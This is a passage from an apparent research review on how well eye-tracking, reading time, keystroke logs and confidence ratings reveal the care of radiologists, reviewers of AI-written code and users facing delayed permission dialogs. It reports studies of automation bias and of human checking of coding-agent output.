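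Calling a long look a decision error assumes that the reader was examining the spot closely. This is a reverse inference, like treating a long decision time as a sign of careful thought, but some independent evidence supports it here. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, recorded how often radiologists looked at a nodule, moved their eyes at least five degrees away and then came back. Four radiologists did this for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 83% of those reported with low confidence, and 86% of those they looked at but did not report. On films without a nodule, they made only 59 such returns in 94 viewings, counting every spot on the film. A reader who keeps comparing one spot with the nearby ribs and blood vessels has probably noticed it.

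Manning and colleagues found that people also look longer at nodules they miss than at normal tissue. They showed 120 chest X-rays containing 81 nodules to eight radiologists, eight radiographers (who take X-rays) and eight first-year students. Five of the radiographers repeated the test after six months of training. The table gives the median time each group spent looking at a spot.

| Group | Normal area, not reported | Nodule, missed | Nodule, reported | Normal area, wrongly reported |
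|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.79 s | 1.0 s | 2.2 s | 2.2 s |
| Radiographers before training | 0.7 s | 1.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.8 s |
| Radiographers after training | 0.55 s | 0.7 s | 2.5 s | 4.0 s |
| Students | 0.68 s | 1.5 s | 3.8 s | 2.0 s |

Radiologists' viewing times for missed nodules and normal areas differed by only about a fifth of a second. But whenever anyone looked at a spot for more than three seconds and did not report it, the spot was a nodule. Manning and colleagues suggest telling image readers that a feature holding their attention for more than two seconds is "probably not innocent".

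That advice doesn't account for how much normal tissue an X-ray contains. The radiologists spent more than two seconds on about 20% of the nodules they looked at but missed, and on roughly 5% of the normal areas they passed over. If a radiologist correctly passed over 500 normal areas for every ten nodules looked at but missed, a two-second rule would flag two of the nodules and about 25 of the normal areas, so more than 90% of the flags would be false alarms.

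But a false alarm of this kind only requires another look, so the flags could still be worthwhile. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, reports that performance improved by 16% when readers looked at an image again with feedback based on their dwell times.

### Different tasks, different errors

Researchers have traditionally thought that the three kinds of error are about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. More recent work on 3D images has found large differences between tasks. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes a study of virtual colonoscopy, in which the reader watches a moving view through a computer reconstruction of the colon. Most errors were recognition errors and very few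 were search errors, perhaps because the moving view carries each growth past the reader's eyes. In 3D breast imaging, search and recognition errors were about equally common when readers missed tiny calcium deposits, but readers had looked briefly at most of the masses they missed.

Computed tomography (CT) gives readers much more to search, because each scan is a stack of slices through the body that they scroll through. In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015) added 157 artificial five-millimetre nodules to 40 lung scans and tracked the eyes of 13 radiologists. They counted any part of the lung within about three centimetres of the gaze as searched. On average, the radiologists searched 26.7% of the lung in 3 minutes and 16 seconds. Those who searched more tended to find more nodules (correlation 0.62).

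One radiologist looked near 124 of the nodules and reported 103 of them. This radiologist made 33 search errors and missed 21 nodules after looking near them. Another looked near 100 and reported 47, with 57 search errors and 53 other misses. Search errors made up 61% of the first radiologist's misses and 52% of the second's, about twice the share in the 1978 study of X-ray films.

The radiologists saw some of the 73% of the lung that they did not search. Rubin and colleagues placed the nodules at random, so radiologists who looked around at random would have looked near only about 27% of them. Every radiologist looked near at least 86, or 55%, so something must have drawn their eyes to the nodules, most likely a glimpse in peripheral vision. Scrolling may make nodules easier to notice this way. Wu and Wolfe (2019) explain in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* that a nodule pops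 in and out of view over a few slices, whereas a blood vessel continues through many.

How a reader scrolls also affects which errors they make. Wu and Wolfe describe a study of 24 radiologists in which "drillers" scrolled quickly through the slices while keeping their eyes on one part of the lung, and "scanners" moved slowly through the slices while looking around each one. According to the lung cancer review, search errors made up 60% of scanners' errors and 30% of drillers' errors. In *Characteristics of expert search behavior* (2021), drilling was more accurate than scanning after accounting for experience, and people who covered more of the image did better.

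### Changing the region or the cut-off

Some misses change category when researchers choose different limits. If the region around lesion A in the invented example extended five degrees instead of 2.8, the fixation four degrees away would count, and the search error would become a recognition error. If the cut-off were two seconds instead of 600 milliseconds, lesion C would no longer be a decision error.

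The region is meant to cover the area where a reader could detect the lesion without moving their eyes, but that area has no sharp edge. Wu and Wolfe cite a study that found a radius of 3.5 degrees most effective for lung nodules. In another study, which showed films for 300 milliseconds, readers still detected half as many nodules when these were five degrees from where they were looking. The area also shrinks when other shapes surround the lesion. A reader could therefore reject lesion A from the corner of their eye, or fail to see a lesion that was well inside the region.

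Choosing the cut-off is just as difficult. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in images with several abnormalities, warns that a single cut-off may misclassify errors because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Carmody and colleagues told three radiologists exactly where to look and showed them each film for between 60 and 480 milliseconds. Detection improved up to 180 milliseconds and then levelled off. Even at 480 milliseconds, the radiologists detected the least visible nodules only about half the time. When a recognition error follows a half-second look, looking longer at the same spot might therefore not have prevented it. Carmody and colleagues think the radiologists needed to compare the spot with the rest of the chest, which the short displays prevented.

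*Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (Mondal, Carter and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the cut-off can matter. The study combined gaze records from two experiments, with 25 and 31 readers. The readers searched 40 CT scans for 91 liver metastases, tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body, and missed 75 of them at least once. Mondal and colleagues added up the time each reader's gaze spent within 40 pixels and two slices of a metastasis. They called a miss a search error if this time was under two seconds and a decision error if it was longer, with no separate category for recognition errors.

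Most misses of 37 metastases were search errors, and at least half the misses of the other 38 were decision errors. With a one-second cut-off, 7 of the 37 moved to the decision group. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might consciously dismiss a metastasis as a harmless cyst in less than two seconds. A long dwell time can also be misleading, because the eye tracker was typically accurate only to about 15 millimetres in the patient's body. A reader who seemed to dwell on a metastasis may have been looking at a blood vessel next to it.

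If the labels reflect why readers miss a lesion, they should predict something besides gaze. Mondal and colleagues tested this with results from ten radiologists who had read the same scans at a normal and a simulated lower radiation dose. A lower dose makes the image noisier, which should increase misses most among lesions that are hard to find. The miss rate rose from 22% to 32% for metastases in the search group and from 7.6% to 10% for those in the decision group. Only the rise in the search group was statistically significant.

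The dose results do not show that the two groups respond differently, so they support the labels less than they appear to. The decision group had far fewer misses, which makes an effect of the same relative size harder to detect. In a direct comparison, the difference in dose's effect between the groups was far from significant (ratio of odds ratios 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.50).

Mondal and colleagues cite a training experiment that provides somewhat better evidence. After 31 readers took a training programme and read the same scans again, search errors fell from 10.8% to 8.1%, but errors in classifying the lesions they had looked at did not fall. The readers may have remembered some of the scans, since only two to five weeks had passed, but it is unclear why memory would have reduced only one kind of error.

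### Looking at a gorilla without noticing it

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) showed that even experts can look straight at something conspicuous and not notice it. They inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of the last lung scan that 24 radiologists searched for nodules. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although people saw it easily in control conditions.

According to Wu and Wolfe, the radiologists spent an average of nearly six seconds on the slices that contained the gorilla and looked at the gorilla for an average of 329 milliseconds. A log of visible time would therefore show nearly six seconds of exposure, and eye-tracking data would show that many of them had looked at the gorilla. Neither record would show that they were searching for small white spots and did not notice the large, dark gorilla.

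Under the 600-millisecond rule, an average look at the gorilla counts as a recognition error, which seems right. But some of the 20 radiologists may have looked longer than average. A 700-millisecond look would count as a decision error, meaning that the radiologist had considered the gorilla and chosen not to report it. Wu and Wolfe think it quite unlikely that anyone did so. A radiologist can therefore look at something for a long time without being aware of it, and the classification has no category for such cases.

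Radiologists have objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, so nobody reading a scan has any reason to watch for one. This is a fair reason not to treat 20 in 24 as the rate at which radiologists overlook real abnormalities. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of such failures in radiology, some of which used medically relevant findings such as a large breast mass. Wu and Wolfe also describe a laboratory task in which people searched for three specific pictures and for anything in three broad categories, such as animals or hats. Participants missed over 30% of the items in the broad categories, even though they knew to look for them.

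### Making readers look everywhere

Carmody and colleagues report an earlier experiment that tested whether radiologists would miss fewer nodules if they were made to look at every part of a chest film. The researchers divided each film into six sections and showed the radiologists one section at a time. The radiologists found no more nodules than when they saw the whole film, and they made 37% more false-positive reports.

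Carmody and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the loss of context. A radiologist who sees a doubtful spot normally compares it with similar structures elsewhere in the chest, but when the film is divided, those structures may be in another section. One radiologist in the experiment switched back and forth between two sections before judging doubtful areas and did not make more false reports with the divided films, which fits the explanation, though it is only one person. Software that made a code reviewer finish one file before opening the next could cause the same problem if judging a line depends on code in another file.

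Showing people which areas they have not looked at has not worked well either. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, expected that showing searchers what they had and had not looked at would reduce misses, but their six experiments found that it did not help. The feedback that improved lung readings by 16% instead directed readers back to places that had already held their attention. A place the reader has lingered on is more likely to contain a lesion than one they skipped, particularly if the reader is an expert. Wu and Wolfe note that radiologists look at less of an image as they gain experience, because they learn which parts do not need a direct look.

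Coverage is therefore an ambiguous measure of care. A radiologist who looks at little of an X-ray may be rushing or may know where to look. Coverage is more informative when compared between two people with similar experience reading the same kind of scan, or between two conditions for the same person, because peripheral vision is then less likely to explain the difference. Wu and Wolfe also trust comparisons of coverage more than any single percentage.

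### Gaze when an AI system has marked the image

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) used eye tracking to test whether radiologists search less carefully when software marks suspicious areas for them. In their study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without an AI system. With the AI, they looked at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but spent 5.4 seconds on the area of each lesion instead of 4.4. Reading time did not change significantly. They also told cancers from normal breasts better, scoring 0.97 instead of 0.93 out of a possible 1, so using coverage to measure care would have wrongly suggested that the AI made them worse.

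In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite change in coverage. Three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had arranged for the boxes to be right 80% of the time. On films where the box correctly marked a nodule, coverage of the lungs was 10.5 percentage points higher with boxes than without, and reading took 4.9 seconds longer. But all three radiologists read the films with boxes first, so they may have been faster without boxes because they were reading the films for the second time. The study also counted toward coverage the areas that the eyes crossed between fixations, when they take in almost nothing, whereas Gommers and colleagues counted only fixations.

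Coverage is a poor measure of how much a radiologist relies on the boxes, as the results for one of the three radiologists illustrate. On the correctly marked films, this radiologist's median coverage of the lungs was 53% with boxes and 47% without, and the time spent looking at the nodule also rose. Yet on 12 films where the boxes failed to mark a nodule, the same radiologist judged 2 correctly with the boxes and 8 without them. Twelve films are too few for a precise estimate, but the radiologist was apparently deferring to the boxes.

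Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of AI mistakes in *Automation bias in action*. Ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly marked something in another 14. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their fixation rate fell by only 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second.

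When the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' fixations also became slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), but their decisions improved. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. Readers looked less both when the AI overlooked a cancer and their decisions got worse, and when it raised a false alarm and their decisions improved, so a supervisor could not have told the two situations apart from the gaze records alone.

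All the readers used the AI in the second round, so practice or memory of the cases could have affected the results. Practice is unlikely to explain why they missed more cancers, but it could easily change how often their eyes pause by 6%. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that correct AI suggestions did not alter the readers' fixations, which is some evidence against a general effect of rereading the cases. Averages over a whole case also do not show whether readers looked at the cancers they missed. Reading time was no better as a sign of care, because it depended on how many marks the AI displayed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

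Gaze records are most useful when they show that a reader never looked near a lesion. In the CT study by Rubin and colleagues, each of the 13 radiologists left at least 14 of the 157 nodules outside the area they searched. That makes at least 182 cases in total, and the radiologists reported the nodule in at most two of them. The number is low partly because a radiologist who glimpses a nodule normally looks at it before marking it, which puts it inside the searched area. Still, a reader who missed a cancer and never fixated within several centimetres of it almost certainly did not examine it closely.

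Neither total reading time nor a reader's own account can establish whether the reader looked at a particular part of a scan. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places they thought they had looked at. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. Eye tracking can show that a reader never looked at an area they remember checking, but it cannot show whether they understood what they saw in the areas they did look at.

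## Gaze, keyboard and cursor records from reviewers of AI-written code

Code reviewers leave more traces than radiologists because they can run the code, edit it and question the agent that wrote it, as well as look at it. *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, recorded most of these traces at once as 36 participants each supervised a coding agent through six short Python tasks. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, a watch measured heart rate and breathing, and software logged their keystrokes, cursor movements, test runs and messages to the agent.

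The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. For example, a program meant to merge overlapping class times also merged back-to-back classes, because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Participants had to get each program to pass the checks before handing it in, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

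The study measures oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight is how participants rated, from 1 to 5 after each task, their confidence in the program and how thoroughly they had checked it. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to get evidence beyond the agent's first answer, such as rereading the requirements or running their own test. Effective oversight is whether they fixed the defect. This is stricter than a catch rate, because noticing the defect without fixing it counts as a miss.

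Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable outcome (39%). The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for the class-times task to 9 in 12 for a billing program.

Confidence was almost useless as a sign of success. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence 4 or 5. Average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a success in the first round of tasks, and 3.94 and 4.22 in the second. Ratings of thoroughness did somewhat better, particularly when the study compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave the ratings afterwards, and someone who has just found and fixed a defect has good reason to think they checked thoroughly.

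### Time, typing and gaze

| Average | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of that time without typing | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Length of eye movements between fixations | 7.1 degrees | 8.4 degrees |

Typing rate, deletions, cursor travel and cursor speed did not differ between fixed and missed defects, and neither did heart rate or breathing.

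Participants who fixed the defect spent more of their time not typing, which is consistent with reading or thinking. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing when participants fixed the defect and 2.5 minutes when they missed it, so about four of the five extra minutes contained no typing. An idle cut-off of a few seconds, like the one in some health record systems, would discard much of this time as inactive.

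However, the share of time without typing may add little information beyond the task's duration. Everyone had to type instructions to the agent. If everyone typed for 3.3 minutes regardless of the outcome, a 5.8-minute task would be 43% free of typing and a 10.8-minute task 69%, only because it lasted longer. The unchanged typing rate is some evidence against this explanation, because the rate over the whole task should have fallen if people typed the same amount in more time. Comparing tasks of equal length would show whether the explanation is right. Outside a laboratory, a pause in typing could also mean that the reviewer was taking a break.

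The gaze results were less consistent. Across all 71 tasks, people made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed the defect. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. The overall difference therefore seems to reflect differences between people rather than how people behave when they check well. Among the same 16, the difference in the length of eye movements was no longer statistically significant. *Looks Fine to Me* concludes that gaze was not a reliable marker on its own.

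### Does the extra time include repairs?

In a statistical model that also included fixation rate, the round and the task's position in the session, longer time on the task was associated with higher odds of fixing the defect (odds ratio 5.32, 95% credible interval 2.50 to 11.35). The average odds were 28 successes to 43 failures, or 0.65, which is a success rate of 39%. Multiplying these odds by 5.32 gives 3.46, a success rate of 78%, so the odds ratio corresponds to roughly double the average success rate, not five times. The ends of the interval correspond to 62% and 88%. The results do not include the amount of extra time the ratio refers to. Models of this kind often use one standard deviation, so the figure should not be read as the effect of one more minute.

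Some of this association must come from repairs. Participants who found a defect still had to correct it, usually by asking the agent, and then test the new version. Most of those who missed it had nothing to repair. *Looks Fine to Me* uses the total task time and doesn't separate the time before a participant noticed the defect from the time after. A participant who noticed the defect after five minutes and spent another five fixing it would be recorded as taking ten minutes, even if someone who missed it had also spent five minutes on the task.

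Five minutes seems long for a repair alone, since the defects were small and the agent could change the code on request, but some participants may have needed several attempts. The study logged messages, edits and test runs, so its data could show how long participants took to first act on the defect. That would be a much better estimate of the checking time associated with detection.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what should be true of a function's output. The programmers had nothing to repair. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

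| Assertion | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 103.4 seconds | 108.4 seconds |
| Incorrect | 97.1 seconds | 123.0 seconds |

Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 27% longer than those who accepted it. In the agent study, fixing a defect took 86% longer than missing it. The tasks were too different for the gap between these percentages to measure repair time, but in the assertion task, catching the error was associated with taking longer even though nobody repaired anything.

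Even this 27% may include time spent after noticing the problem. When ten more programmers did the task while thinking aloud, they often constructed an example on which the assertion would fail, usually to confirm a suspicion. In those cases, they took longer because they had already noticed the error.

As with the airport screeners, approval times barely differed between mistaken and correct decisions. Programmers who wrongly accepted an assertion took about six seconds less than those who rightly accepted one.

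Extra time did not always help, either. With an accurate explanation beside the assertion, programmers took an average of 114.5 seconds instead of 94.3 but were not significantly more accurate. They apparently took longer because they also read the explanation. When the explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were more confident than with no explanation and less accurate than with a full one.

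### Accepting wrong suggestions with one key

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied much smaller decisions. The researchers gave 55 programming students an assistant that suggested one line of code at a time, which the students could accept by pressing Tab. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that counted down where the program needed to count up. Students who looked at suggestions longer before acting accepted somewhat fewer of the wrong ones, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and on the edge of statistical significance.

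Dwell time in this study ran until the student did anything, including continuing to type. It averaged 12 seconds, far longer than anyone needs to read one line, so students probably spent much of it thinking about the rest of the program. Hutchison and colleagues also averaged dwell time over a whole session, so the correlation does not show how long students looked at the wrong suggestions.

How often students accepted suggestions with Tab predicted failure much more strongly (0.73). Part of this link is automatic, since pressing Tab on a wrong suggestion raises both numbers. But it also shows that students who accepted many suggestions did not reliably reject the bad ones. Acceptance rates are more useful here than at permission prompts, where nearly everyone approves nearly everything, because students varied far more. Ten of the 55 immediately changed or deleted any suggestion they accepted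 with Tab.

### Where checking broke down

The most informative part of *Looks Fine to Me* is its account of what participants checked. The researchers read each participant's messages to the agent and the tests they ran to work out how far they got towards finding the silent defect.

The billing program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from each member's total, but the agent's version ignored them. A participant could find this defect by reading the code or by testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should bring the total to zero. Rerunning the supplied example, asking the agent in general terms to "check" its code, or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

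| How far the participant got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did extra checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested a risk specific to the task. Spending longer on the same checks would have achieved little, because rerunning a supplied example that had passed would give the same result. The five participants who produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it resemble radiologists who look at a lesion for a long time and don't report it.

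Counting checks would not have shown in which tasks participants missed the defect. They did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, including most of those in which they missed it. After the first three tasks, they saw how their programs had performed. They then did extra checks about as often as before (91% of tasks, compared with 92%), but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. They may have learned what to test, or become suspicious. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

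A company could not easily copy this analysis for its own reviews. The researchers had to know the defect before they could judge whether a test would expose it, and on an ordinary code change nobody knows in advance where the defect is or whether there is one. Even knowing the defect, two researchers coding the same sample agreed only 75% of the time. A log could still record whether the reviewer's tests covered each stated requirement, which would have caught some of the generic checking.

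Programmers more skilled in Python also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may also have made people check better for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the study describes the result as suggestive. If the effect is real, it could be worth recording which items a reviewer has just seen, along with their time on the current one.

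### Longer looks at code labelled as AI-generated

People may look longer at code because they believe an AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files, each about 77 lines long. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for only some participants, so differences in the code itself could not explain the results.

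The label made participants look longer at the more complex passages. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (33%) longer on a six-line passage. The label made almost no difference on very short or simple passages.

The label did not change the length of saccades, the rapid jumps the eye makes between fixations. Khojah and colleagues measure thoroughness by saccade length, taking short jumps to indicate close reading and long ones to indicate skimming. Participants spent longer reviewing the labelled code but were no more thorough by this measure, although many said they had been more careful with it.

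Saccade length is a debatable measure of thoroughness, because a reviewer whose eyes make long jumps may be carefully checking a function against the code that calls it. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used it in their review. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. Part of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the prompt rather than from distrust of AI.

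The researchers planted faults in the files but deliberately did not score whether participants found them, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The study therefore cannot show whether the 60% increase in looking led to a better review.

*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) did score accuracy, but it tested a different label. In the experiment, 37 students reviewed six fixes to a Java program, each marked as either high or low priority. Students spent longer on high-priority fixes than on low-priority ones (449 seconds, compared with 406), and their total fixation time was also longer (271 seconds, compared with 236). They judged about 70% of the high-priority fixes and 63% of the low-priority ones correctly. This difference was not statistically significant, but with 222 reviews the study could easily have missed a real improvement of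 that size. Students also rated the quality of high-priority fixes higher, so the label affected their opinion of the code as well as their effort.

### Looking at the faulty line

Some studies have recorded whether programmers look at the faulty line. According to Khojah and colleagues, Chandrika and colleagues found in 2017 that the time reviewers spent fixating on faulty code was correlated with the number of bugs they found. However, reviewers may have looked longer because they had already found the bugs, just as doctors look longer at an adenoma once they have found it.

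Programmers can also look at a fault without recognising it. In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 21 programmers as they searched for real bugs in three large programs. Participants had up to half an hour for each bug and could read the code but not run it. Even when they gave a wrong location, they had often looked at a faulty line at least briefly.

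About 59% of successful participants' fixations were on pieces of code that they looked at more than once, compared with 51% for less successful attempts. Their eyes also moved a shorter distance between fixations (126 pixels on average, compared with 137), which gives some support to using saccade length as a measure of close reading. The number of fixations and their average duration did not differ significantly.

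Smith and colleagues point out that some participants did better than others throughout, so these differences may partly reflect skill. The agent study supports this possibility, since its gaze differences weakened or reversed when people were compared with themselves. Reviewers could also return to a line because they suspect it, just as radiologists kept going back to doubtful nodules. In one successful attempt, the programmer reached the faulty line after about seven minutes and then read other code for much of the next eleven before answering.

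Lopez (2025), in *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis*, compared the gaze of students who answered Java exercises correctly with that of students who answered incorrectly. The study divided the screen into a grid of 400 rectangles and shaded each by the number of fixations in it. For three exercises done by 30 students, the maps for right and wrong answers looked much alike. Students who answered wrongly had often looked near the faulty line too.

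The study's statistical tests were less clear, showing no difference between the groups on one exercise and significant differences on the other two (p < 0.001). The test statistics suggest that Lopez compared the 400 counts for one group with the 400 for the other, regardless of where each rectangle was on the screen. Such a test could show that one group's fixations were more numerous or more concentrated, but not that the groups looked in different places. The study is therefore weak evidence in either direction, though the overlap in the maps is consistent with Smith and colleagues' findings.

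Gaze records may become easier to collect outside laboratories. In *GAZEAIDE*, Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype from the programming software company JetBrains that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which lines a developer looks at and for how long. They say that these records estimate exposure, "not fixations or understanding", and they have not yet tested how accurately the tool identifies individual lines during normal reading. If it is off by even one line, it could record that a reviewer looked at a fault they had skipped. An optional feature fades code the developer has already viewed. If returning to a faulty line helps reviewers recognise the fault, fading that line after a first glance could make them less likely to find it.

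## Minimum review times and delayed confirmation buttons

Fading the code a developer has already viewed is meant to influence where they look. A blunter approach is to control when a reviewer can answer. A dialog can grey out its "approve" button for a few seconds, sometimes with a visible countdown. A licence agreement can unlock its "accept" button only after the user scrolls to the end, and a decision aid can delay showing its advice. An organisation can also set a minimum time per item by policy, like the hospital that asked for seven-minute colonoscopy withdrawals and found no significant rise in polyps detected.

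These designs have different purposes. Web browsers briefly disable the buttons in some security dialogs to prevent unintended clicks. A malicious page can ask a visitor to double-click a certain spot, then open an installation dialog between the two clicks so that the second one lands on "install". Disabling the button at first prevents this, even if the visitor reads nothing. The same delay would protect a developer who presses Enter in a terminal just as an agent's permission prompt appears.

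A button that unlocks only after the reviewer scrolls through the text ensures that the text has appeared on the screen. This helps people who would otherwise miss a warning below the edge of the window, but scrolling is not evidence that they read it.

Delays of five seconds or more usually have a more ambitious purpose, which is to get people to evaluate the item.

### What a wait changes

A minimum time makes skipping the check less rewarding. Let *r* be the time a careful check takes, *q* the time a quick click takes and *m* the minimum. The time a reviewer saves by not checking is

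saving = max(*r*, *m*) − max(*q*, *m*)

Suppose a careful check of a command takes 8 seconds and a quick click takes 1. With no minimum, skipping the check saves 7 seconds. A 5-second minimum reduces the saving to 3 seconds, and a 10-second minimum removes it.

The formula holds only if the reviewer has nothing better to do during the wait. A reviewer who answers a message until the button unlocks still saves 7 seconds of attention, however long the minimum review time is. Long waits make this more likely because they leave enough time to start something else.

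A delay also doesn't show reviewers what to check, and a countdown may draw their attention away from the command and toward the button.

### Fake installation dialogs

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues compared a delay with designs that direct people to the important detail. They paid people to try out online games, and the third game appeared to need new software. An imitation Windows dialog then asked 2,277 people whether to install it. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for about half of them and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for the rest.

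In some versions of the dialog, a yellow highlight moved from the install option to the publisher's name, either alone or with a five-second delay before the install option worked. Other versions required people to move the cursor across the name or retype it. People could always cancel immediately.

| Design | Installed, real name | Installed, fake name | Installed without being able to identify the fake name |
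|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Highlight | 70% | 43% | 34% |
| Highlight and delay | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| Swipe across the name | 56% | 36% | 26% |
| Retype the name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the plain dialog, people installed the software almost as often under the fake name as under the real one, so most were apparently not evaluating the publisher. Adding the delay to the highlight reduced installations under the fake name by 11 percentage points, but it also reduced those under the real name by 10. Judged by these two figures alone, the delay seems mostly to have discouraged people from installing anything. However, the share who installed without being able to identify the fake name (last column) fell from 34% to 15%, so some people probably used the time to read. Another version disabled the install option for about four seconds without the highlight, but it gradually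 revealed the publisher's name during that time. No version had only a delay, so the experiment does not show what a greyed-out button achieves by itself.

Some people read the name and installed the software anyway. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the software, 23 later picked that name from a list. In pilot tests, people who recognised errors in the name but still installed the software often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software, a belief that a delay would not correct.

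Requiring an extra click did little. In one version, people had to click "OK" in a small window asking them to look at the publisher, and 55% still went ahead with the installation when the publisher's name was fake.

In a second experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether a longer delay was better. A game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer.

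| Design | Allowed the cookie | Allowed access to all files |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 57% | 51% |
| Highlight and 5-second delay | 36% | 27% |
| Highlight and 10-second delay | 24% | 19% |

The extra five seconds reduced approvals of the harmless request at least as much as approvals of the dangerous one. The delay groups had only about 35 people for each request, so these figures are rough, but they don't suggest that a longer wait helped people tell the requests apart. An organisation that counted only refusals of dangerous requests would have preferred the ten-second delay.

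### Learning to wait it out

People in those experiments saw the dialog once, whereas a developer may see dozens of permission prompts in a session. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) tested how repetition changes the effect of each design. Participants had to dismiss as many dialogs as they could by clicking "yes". A status line in each dialog showed a useless count of the dialogs dismissed so far. After a set number of repetitions, the line told participants to click "no" to finish early. The researchers counted how many people did so the first time the instruction appeared.

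The table uses the full results from *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (Bravo-Lillo, 2014) for the 2,567 people who finished. Each person experienced one design and one number of repetitions.

| Design | Pressed "no" after 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 | Median time on the 20th dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 47% | 40% | 21% | 1.2 seconds |
| Highlight and delay | 83% | 80% | 60% | 6.8 seconds |
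| Swipe across the line | 58% | 54% | 55% | 3.9 seconds |
| Retype the line | 71% | 76% | 87% | 12.9 seconds |

After 20 dialogs, people with the delay were nearly three times as likely to notice the change as people with the plain dialog. But the delay did not significantly slow the decline that came with repetition. In the groups with the longest exposure, only 44% noticed with the delay, compared with 59% who had to swipe and 87% who had to retype. (The thesis gives the length of that exposure as 150 seconds, but the delay group's median of 50 dialogs would have taken at least four minutes.)

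*Your Attention Please* reports an earlier version of the experiment. With the delay, the median response time fell from 15 seconds on the first dialog to 7 halfway through, then stayed at about 7. People seem to have learned roughly when the button would unlock and clicked soon afterwards.

Designs that make people interact with the detail appear to hold attention better, but the benefit may be smaller than the experiment suggests. Retyping became more effective with repetition, whereas repetition would be expected to reduce attention. Bravo-Lillo suggests that people grew tired of the task and became keener to finish early. The same motive might have improved the results for the other tedious designs. Permission prompts create the opposite incentive, because approving is usually the quickest way to get on with the work.

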